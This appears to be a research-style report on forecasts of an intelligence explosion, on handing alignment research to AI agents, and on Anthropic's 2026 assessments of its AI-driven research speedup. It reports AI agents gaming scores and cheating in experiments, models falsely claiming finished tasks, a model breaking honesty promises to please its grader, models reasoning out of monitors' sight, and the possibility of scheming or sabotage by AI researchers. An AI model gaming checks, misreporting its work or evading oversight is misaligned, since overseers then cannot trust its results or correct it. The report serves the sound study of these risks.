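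Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress that this model combines. Efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 on both.

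Tadepalli estimates capability returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns of 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52), so efficiency is the more likely obstacle to an explosion. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The speed of efficiency progress affects the outcome most. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

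Better AI models probably don't yet speed up AI research enough for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or human staff, each one-point gain on an index of model capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is rising.

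A lab that expects an intelligence explosion can feel the pressure before one begins. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. That gives the leading lab a reason to go faster and makes it more afraid of falling behind.

### Limits on computing power, experiments and institutions

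AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that whether this need prevents an explosion depends largely on how well more thinking can substitute for more experiments. If it substitutes poorly (an elasticity of substitution below 1), research output has a ceiling however capable the AI researchers become. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that human researchers could have caused one by themselves. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but researchers can sometimes learn about large models from very small ones. The 49% figure doesn't account for the compute limit because Tadepalli's model leaves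 it out.

The time each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits growth. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a definite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Taken literally, the figures from Chan and colleagues imply infinitely many doublings within about 19 months, with the later ones taking almost no time. Yet a large training run can take three months or more. Labs can avoid some of this delay by improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far that can go. The limit rules out the most extreme curves, but it may not help a lab with a short lead, since a rival could overtake it with one or two large improvements three months apart.

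*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expects AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argues that AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI might speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials would still take years. If this is right, a rival that pulled ahead would need time to turn its advantage into power over others, and the deadline would be less strict than the argument for handing over early assumes. Slow institutions would offer less protection against an AI that escaped its developer's control, because it would not need anyone's permission to act.

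Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team still takes recursive self-improvement seriously and plans to repeat the test with better models. Their result makes an intelligence explosion look less likely, but it also weakens the case for handing over, because much of the alignment work that AI would be given is open-ended. A careful lab would be in the worst position if AI could speed up capabilities research, where results are easier to grade, before it could do the alignment research.

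### How quickly a lead can disappear

A calculation shows why a lab might feel it has no time to verify its AI researchers. Suppose it leads its rival by *L* weeks of ordinary progress, meaning progress at the pace of a lab without AI help. Each calendar week, the leader makes *a* weeks of ordinary progress and the rival makes *b*. If *b* is larger than *a*, the lead is gone after *L*/(*b* − *a*) calendar weeks.

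With L = 13, a = 1 and b = 3, the lead lasts 6.5 weeks. If the leader needs three months to verify its AI researchers, the rival overtakes it halfway through. But if the leader can meanwhile run at a = 2 by using AI researchers whose work people check, the lead lasts 13 weeks, which is just long enough.

If both labs run at the same speed, the lead stays the same size, but the faster they run, the less time the leader can stop before the rival catches up. The leader could halt completely for 13 weeks if both run at speed 1, but for only a little over four weeks if both run at speed 3.

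The example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes the rival can already go three times as fast. If that speed comes from AI researchers, the rival needs ones about as good as those the leader is holding back, and it may not have them until it has made up much of the 13 weeks at a slower pace. But the example also keeps the rival's speed constant. In an intelligence explosion that speed would keep rising, so the last part of the lead would disappear fastest.

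### Replies to the argument

Handing over to a misaligned AI may be irreversible, whereas a lab that falls behind may still recover. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement could let a single misaligned AI deliberately corrupt all the AI systems after it. Comparing only total risk also leaves out timing. A catastrophe in the sixth month is less bad than one in the first, because in the months between, the rival might fail or governments might agree on a way to slow down.

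The calculation also treats b as fixed, but b may depend on the leader's own speed. If the leader hands over and speeds up to 3, a rival that would have stayed at 1 may hand over too. The leader then keeps its lead, but both labs depend on unverified AI researchers. Rival countries could respond more drastically. Chan and colleagues warn that if a state looked likely to turn a modest lead into a decisive one, its rivals might take or threaten pre-emptive action.

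The argument also depends on guesses that people make under pressure about how much safety work remains, how long the lead will last, how likely their own AI is to be scheming, and how dangerous the rival's AI would be. A plausible change to any of these guesses can reverse the conclusion.

Greenblatt and Stastny worry more about the opposite bias. Handing over sounds more frightening than training a better model, so a company may put off preparing for a handover while it keeps increasing its models' capabilities. It may also defer to its AI researchers wherever that is profitable, while denying that it does so. The company would then take on most of the risk of a handover, but its AI researchers would do little of the hard-to-check safety work that was supposed to justify it.

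### Conditions for a safer handover

Greenblatt and Stastny's first condition is that the AI must not be scheming. The lab must establish this separately before it can rely on behavioural tests. It must also rule out other causes of misleading results, such as tampered training data or inputs that could hijack the model after testing.

The AI must also work well on tasks that nobody can check. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest it should match top human experts in safety research and strategic judgment, and remain reliable through the equivalent of decades of work. It should also be corrigible, meaning that it lets the people officially in charge correct it or shut it down. Overall, they would accept a situation about as safe as having a group of fairly virtuous human safety researchers do the same work.

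Several of the proposed tests are meant to deal with the lack of known answers. A lab could withhold a well-understood field's results from an AI's training data and see whether the AI can rediscover them. It could do the same with unpublished alignment research by humans. It could also train models under weaker supervision and measure how much their behaviour deteriorates, which might indicate what will happen on tasks that people can't supervise. Before relying on an AI for several months, the lab could run a trial a fifth as long.

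Greenblatt and Stastny still expect this testing to be hard. They think it would be much easier with a few years to spare and would probably be a mess if the lab had only a few months. Meeting the conditions therefore takes time that, under the argument's premise, the lab doesn't have.

Some of the shortfall might not matter. If the first AI systems are good enough, they could make their successors better aligned and wiser, and each generation could do the same for the next. Greenblatt and Stastny call this the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. People could also keep making the strategic decisions until the AI is better at those too.

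Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a similar list for a different purpose. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because it could become wiser than people. The list includes stable preferences, strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, success with lower-stakes decisions such as running a company, and a period in which humans and AI decide together. But Bentham's Bulldog would wait until AI was immensely more intelligent than people before giving it most decisions, while Greenblatt and Stastny want to start with the least capable AI that can do the job, because they consider it easier to trust.

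### Would trustworthy AI slow down?

Some people who expect a handover hope the AI systems would slow progress down. If the systems shared human values, they would be alarmed at how little time there was to verify their successors. They might also be better than people at negotiating with rivals. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest the AI systems could gain time by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, and by promoting useful policies. The systems could also share alignment methods with other developers. A month's lead might then be enough, because the AI systems could extend it.

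However, the company would have to let them. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that its leaders might ignore advice to slow down, or tell the AI to go nearly as fast as possible. An AI with good judgment might also tell employees that the company has been reckless, which gives the company a reason to train it not to.

A slowdown wouldn't prove that the AI was trustworthy either. A misaligned AI might also want to slow down because its successors may not share its goals, although it may need to move quickly before anyone discovers that it is misaligned. A lab could test part of the hope by asking its AI researchers for a plan to slow the race and having people judge the plan while they still control the decision.

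## Anthropic's experiment with AI agents doing alignment research

The case for handing alignment research over to AI early assumes that AI can do it at least as well as people, and much faster. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI did so on one problem. A team of Claude agents (copies of the model that could run code and experiments on their own) closed 97% of a performance gap in five days, after two human researchers had closed 23% of it in seven days.

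### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using feedback that contains mistakes. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, with a weak AI model in place of the people. The weak model labels a set of training examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model learns from those labels. If the stronger model merely copies the weak one, it will be no better. The aim is to find a training method that draws out what the stronger model already knows, so that it gets right some of what the weak model got wrong.

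Wen and colleagues score each method by the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is how well the student performs when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, a student that reached 64.6% would score 0.23, and one that reached 79.4% would score 0.97.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and access to a server that returned a score for any method it submitted. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

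The comparison with humans favored the agents. The two people worked eight hours a day for a week, 112 hours in total, and they tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which let them keep lucky results. But these advantages probably don't explain the whole difference, since the agents' best method also did well on tasks they hadn't worked on.

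The agents did better with a little human direction. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

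### Cheating and failed transfer

The agents cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On a maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the code they were supposed to be judging. Others retrained with many random starting values and kept whichever run happened to score best, or inferred a few hidden answers from changes in their score. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues also found that some maths and coding shortcuts kept working on test questions from different or harder sources, which usually expose shortcuts.

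The honest methods transferred unevenly. The best one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still about double the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because they used a simple way of extracting the model's preferences. Testing one method on one model isn't enough to show whether the agents' ideas work at full scale, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

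In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small models to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks at once, while the researchers kept another benchmark hidden. The best methods improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over.

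Experienced human researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

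One part of the August work comes close to what a lab would want from a handover. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Both figures cover only the ten failures. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

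### Why the result tempts a lab to defer

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. A lab can also add agents far more easily than hire people, and Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. In August the agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, which may even make human guidance look unnecessary. A lab with a close rival could easily conclude that people are slowing down its safety work.

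But neither experiment involved deferring in the full sense. People chose the problems, set the rules, designed the scoring and decided what counted as cheating. In the April experiment they also had the correct answers, which are needed to calculate the score. If the student were a model that knew more than any person, nobody could supply the labels needed to find the ceiling. A lab could test a training method on easier questions and assume it would work equally well on the hard ones, but the result on Claude Sonnet 4 shows that this assumption can fail.

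Anthropic says it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are messier. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge vaguer work, such as how well someone has planned a research project. Bowkis and colleagues argue that any such plan is hard to check, because nobody can directly measure whether the training carried over to work that nobody can grade. They suggest taking tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, and testing whether non-experts with AI help reach the experts' verdict. This would show which methods improve human judgment, but not whether they still work where there are no experts.

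### Research checked by results and research checked by argument

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, explained in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) why success on one kind of research may be weak evidence of success on another. Research is easiest to check when the goal is to raise a number, as in both of Anthropic's experiments. Most science has no single number, but people can still test its predictions by experiment or check its mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging such work, and that it includes a lot of alignment research, such as much of the study of models' internal workings.

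He uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy is a typical example, because people argue and reach a view but never learn whether it is right. In alignment, this work includes identifying how an AI could become dangerous, choosing an overall strategy and building the argument that a system is safe. Experts disagree about such questions for years, so their approval is weak evidence that an AI's answer is right.

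Some questions that could once only be argued about can now be partly tested by experiment, such as whether a model might pretend to be aligned. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that this could produce AI researchers as good as the best human ones without any major conceptual advance that only argument could check. But someone would still have to combine the evidence into a judgment about how safe the AI is, which is the judgment a lab most needs to get right before it defers to the AI, and he regards that step as at least partly conceptual.

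Carlsmith describes several ways automating alignment research could fail. An AI that isn't scheming might pander to its reviewers' opinions, game the score or produce work that nobody knows how to assess. A scheming AI might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. If the lab can't rule out scheming, he would want people to use the AI only for work they can check robustly, and only until they have a better option.

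Carlsmith worries most directly about more practical failures. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. A lab might also put too little effort into adapting its AI to the task, or get a capable and trustworthy AI researcher but not give it enough time or computing power. He thinks extra time would be extremely valuable even after a lab had successfully automated alignment research. Race pressure could therefore make the plan fail even if the AI did nothing wrong.

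### Capabilities research is hard to grade too

One reply is that capabilities research has many of the same problems, since its models also cheat on tests and flatter their users. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing a task in 29% of samples. If AI can't be trusted on work that is hard to grade, capabilities research will slow down as well. Companies also have a strong commercial incentive to solve the problem, because they want to sell AI that can design products or look for cures. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because labs might automate capabilities research well before other sciences, and the solutions could then arrive too late to help with alignment.

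Bowkis and colleagues counter that mistakes in capabilities research are easier to notice and repair, because they soon show up in benchmark scores. Researchers in other sciences have time to correct mistakes slowly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and they changed their minds only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. A lab relying on a mistaken safety assessment may not have that long to find its error.

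The counter-reply is convincing for failures that would appear only when a model had a real opportunity to do serious harm, but weaker for failures that show up in everyday use. Users notice sycophancy, for example, and labs can measure it and train against it, which is partly why the August experiment was possible. The two fields therefore differ in degree, and the difference depends on how much harm a failure does before anyone sees it.

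### Newer models are becoming harder to check

In the August experiment, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the agents' transcripts to look for cheating. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that this copy caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts to cheat still tended to appear in its written reasoning. The company warned that this might not be true of future models.

Later evidence supports the warning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on frontier models before their release. They find that many properties that let people catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. One is how much a model needs to write down to solve a problem. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could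 solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the future. It finds that models that predict text better after initial training also reason better without writing down their steps. If so, greater capability itself causes part of the problem. OpenAI measured abilities that could make monitoring harder, which it calls imperfect proxies, but did not measure how often monitoring fails.

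Good test scores may also be getting less informative. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

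The researchers ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had received safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks, so released models may behave differently. But a model that aims for its grader's approval will look aligned as long as the grader is right. Such a model could do very well in an experiment like Anthropic's and badly on conceptual research, where the grader is a person who may miss its mistakes.

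The amount of material also makes the agents' research harder to check. In *Transect* (2026), Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues examined a single AI research task on which agents had produced almost 13 million tokens. The agents put most of their effort into running the work and writing it up, and showed little sign of a sustained search for new hypotheses. A reviewer who read only the finished paper might not have noticed this. The team built software that helps people navigate such transcripts, so the tools for checking are improving too.

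Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team and co-wrote the paper on the April experiment, has said that frontier models become more aligned with each generation, according to Transformer. This is compatible with AISI's findings, because a model could misbehave less often and still be harder to check, leaving a lab less confident that it had caught the remaining misbehavior.

### Which research competition would favour

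Competition would probably push labs to use AI agents for the alignment research that is easiest to score. Agents are cheapest and most reliable at that work, and a lab can quickly show customers a better safety score. By contrast, Transformer found few people building tests of whether an AI is fit to do safety research.

Suppose a lab has 20 alignment researchers, and half of them work on problems with a score. If agents take over those problems and do a hundred times as much work on them, the ten people they replace can move to the other problems, which only doubles the work done there. Nearly all the new evidence in the lab's next safety assessment would then come from the scored research, even if the main uncertainty lay elsewhere.

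Wen and colleagues see the same division of labour as an advantage, because it frees people's time for the vaguer and riskier work that most needs human judgment. A lab with no reason to hurry might well spend that time on such work, but a lab in a race could use it to release the next model sooner.

Research that can be scored can still be what a lab needs. A general solution to the April problem would help people supervise models more capable than themselves, which would help with verification. The August work mainly reduces failures that labs already know how to measure. A lab under pressure has more reason to fund work like August's, because the benefit appears in its next model.

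Letting the AI researchers choose between research directions wouldn't necessarily help, since Bowkis and colleagues count that choice among the tasks that people can't grade reliably. The agents also tended to stay with familiar ideas. In August, 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique. Their scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas declined slightly, so a lab that watched only the scores would have had no reason to intervene.

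## How Anthropic judged its own research speedup, February to November 2026

The more AI researchers speed up a lab, the less time people have to notice mistakes in the AI's work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, therefore includes a research-acceleration threshold, which is reached when AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. It concluded in February 2026 that it had not, and in November that it had. Between those dates, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined much of Anthropic's reasoning.

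### A survey of 16 people

In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", based on the limits of its best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company thought the danger would become serious once AI could do nearly everything people do to advance a field, and it used AI research as the test case. It asked whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, reasoning that a model that couldn't was far from replacing the whole research staff.

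Anthropic could no longer answer even this question with automated tests. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of internal research tasks. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.613. The company also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with little confidence, that the pace had been fairly steady for about a year.

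Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. According to the risk report, none of them thought it more likely than not that the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They said the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

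In May, METR concluded that this evidence did not adequately support the "very low" rating. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several problems with the survey. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so a researcher who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The introduction stated that staff's answers were a main input into whether the model reached ASL-4, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" within three months.

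Five of the 16 had given a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up could only correct mistakes that overstated the risk.

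METR also found a gap in the argument, because showing that a model can't replace the whole staff doesn't show that it can't dramatically accelerate AI progress. AI might do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research, and that could speed up progress enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without a credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Anthropic had probably reached the right conclusion, but its method could also have cleared a more dangerous model. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review but allowed its publication without redactions.

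### Deciding whether AI deserved the credit

By April Anthropic was assessing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and had to explain signs of faster progress. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an outside summary of the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model), lists the company's four reasons for not attributing the acceleration to AI. Through interviews, the company had traced the gains to particular advances by human researchers. Early claims that AI had made large research contributions had not held up when the company investigated them. Staff were about four times as productive with AI, which Anthropic considered far too small a gain to double the pace of progress. The measure of progress was also backward-looking, because a model's scores depend on the research that went into building it, not on what the model can contribute to research.

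The measure is also less reassuring because it looks backward. If Mythos Preview was speeding up research in April, the effect would appear in a later model's scores, so a lab that waits for those scores learns about the acceleration months after it starts.

The fourfold figure also drew criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. It urged Anthropic to state what the company and its leading researchers believed, or to drop the survey from its system cards if the company didn't consider the results meaningful.

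### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the policy since the previous report, so Anthropic didn't apply quite the same test in both. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company judged in the August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but didn't believe that AI had doubled the pace.

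Anthropic was less certain in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR read both versions and calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

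Anthropic's public statement that the speedup was below two was accurate, but it made the company look further from its threshold than its own figures did. A reader could reasonably imagine a speedup of 1.3, whereas the estimate was 1.97, which differs from 2 by far less than the uncertainty in the estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

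### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR also made its own measurement. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, which METR did not ask to try itself.

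Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR also found that the public August report had understated the acceleration.

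The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change look more likely. They also show that outsiders can learn little from product launches, since a model may be helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger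 "Model 2"* (2026) describes one internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR called this figure a guess, and Anthropic's own staff didn't agree on a figure. If 80% is right and the pace of progress has doubled, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI's research speedup would then be 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

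METR gave several reasons the acceleration might be smaller than it looks. The gains may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, with slower progress on messier work. When METR included models from all developers in the index, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

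Other findings point towards further acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding progress back. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it soon might.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses in its opening note that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could describe which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, METR thought readers still had to trust its judgment much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish,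 the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up research, but that the amount was hard to determine.

### Why eight times the code does not mean eight times the progress

The eightfold rise in merged code, the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported, and a speedup of less than twofold in overall progress could all be right, because they measure different parts of the process.

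Coding is only one part of research, so when it speeds up, the other parts limit the overall pace. Faster coding also changes what people write. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Many of the extra experiments will be less valuable than the ones people chose when time was scarce.

Even a real gain in researcher productivity produces a smaller gain in overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains that models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because labs train with more computing power. Suppose each source supplied half of past progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2.

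Better methods in turn require experiments, and experiments need computing power as well as people. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of the researchers' work. Tripling it takes nine times as much work. If *u* is the productivity gain, overall progress speeds up by:

(1 + √*u*) / 2

The table applies this formula to three sets of estimates from Anthropic's staff.

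| Estimate | Productivity gain (*u*) | Implied speedup in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| February survey, median of 16 staff | 2 | 1.2 |
| March poll, median of 130 staff | 4 | 1.5 |
| October polls, average | 12 | 2.2 |

The middle row supports Anthropic's reasoning in April that a fourfold gain was not enough to double the pace. The last row is consistent with METR's estimate but is weak evidence, because staff voted in those polls by adding emoji to Slack messages, and METR considered the results very loose. METR had also criticised the February survey, partly because its own randomised trials had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI helps them.

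The formula also leaves out diminishing returns, which require the productivity gain to keep growing just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra estimates that doubling progress at the outset takes a gain of about four to nine times, and she thinks that after several months at the faster pace it may take about ten. She is uncertain about this, and a different balance between people and computing power would change all of these numbers.

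### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic's views on the threshold next appeared in documents for its planned share offering, three versions of which Zinner compared. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated in a second amendment that it had met the threshold.

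This determination rested on the company's expectations for its next models and on how fast its research was moving as a whole, not on the observed abilities of any current model. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that Anthropic did not think the model met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's statement was only about that model, while the determination was about where the company's research is heading.

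The policy allows for both kinds of judgment. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. Anthropic has to compare that pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI helped much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

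People can disagree about the speedup because there are two baselines. METR's central guesses put the pace at double the old one, but only about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Cotra compared it with the old pace and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Judging by expectation has a clear advantage over waiting for benchmarks that lag behind the research. But it depends on forecasts, and Anthropic's forecasts for future models are among the material METR could not publish. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

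### What the determination required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down, since in February the company had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Under the policy, Anthropic instead plans to record all critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It calls this "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic alignment assessments, in which researchers would examine models' internal workings and try to provoke bad behaviour. It wants its internal testing to become better at finding ways around a model's safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. Risk reports are to describe progress on these plans, subject to outside review.

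These plans address the right danger. The filing warns that as Claude takes on more of the company's work, Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes", to the point where people struggle to understand and control them. Anthropic would then be deferring to AI researchers by default, without anyone having decided that the evidence justified it. But the plans rely partly on AI to monitor AI, and that monitoring would also need to be verified.

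The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. In November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold, and it promised further reports. The determination therefore gave outsiders a warning but did not limit how much research Anthropic could hand to AI in the meantime.

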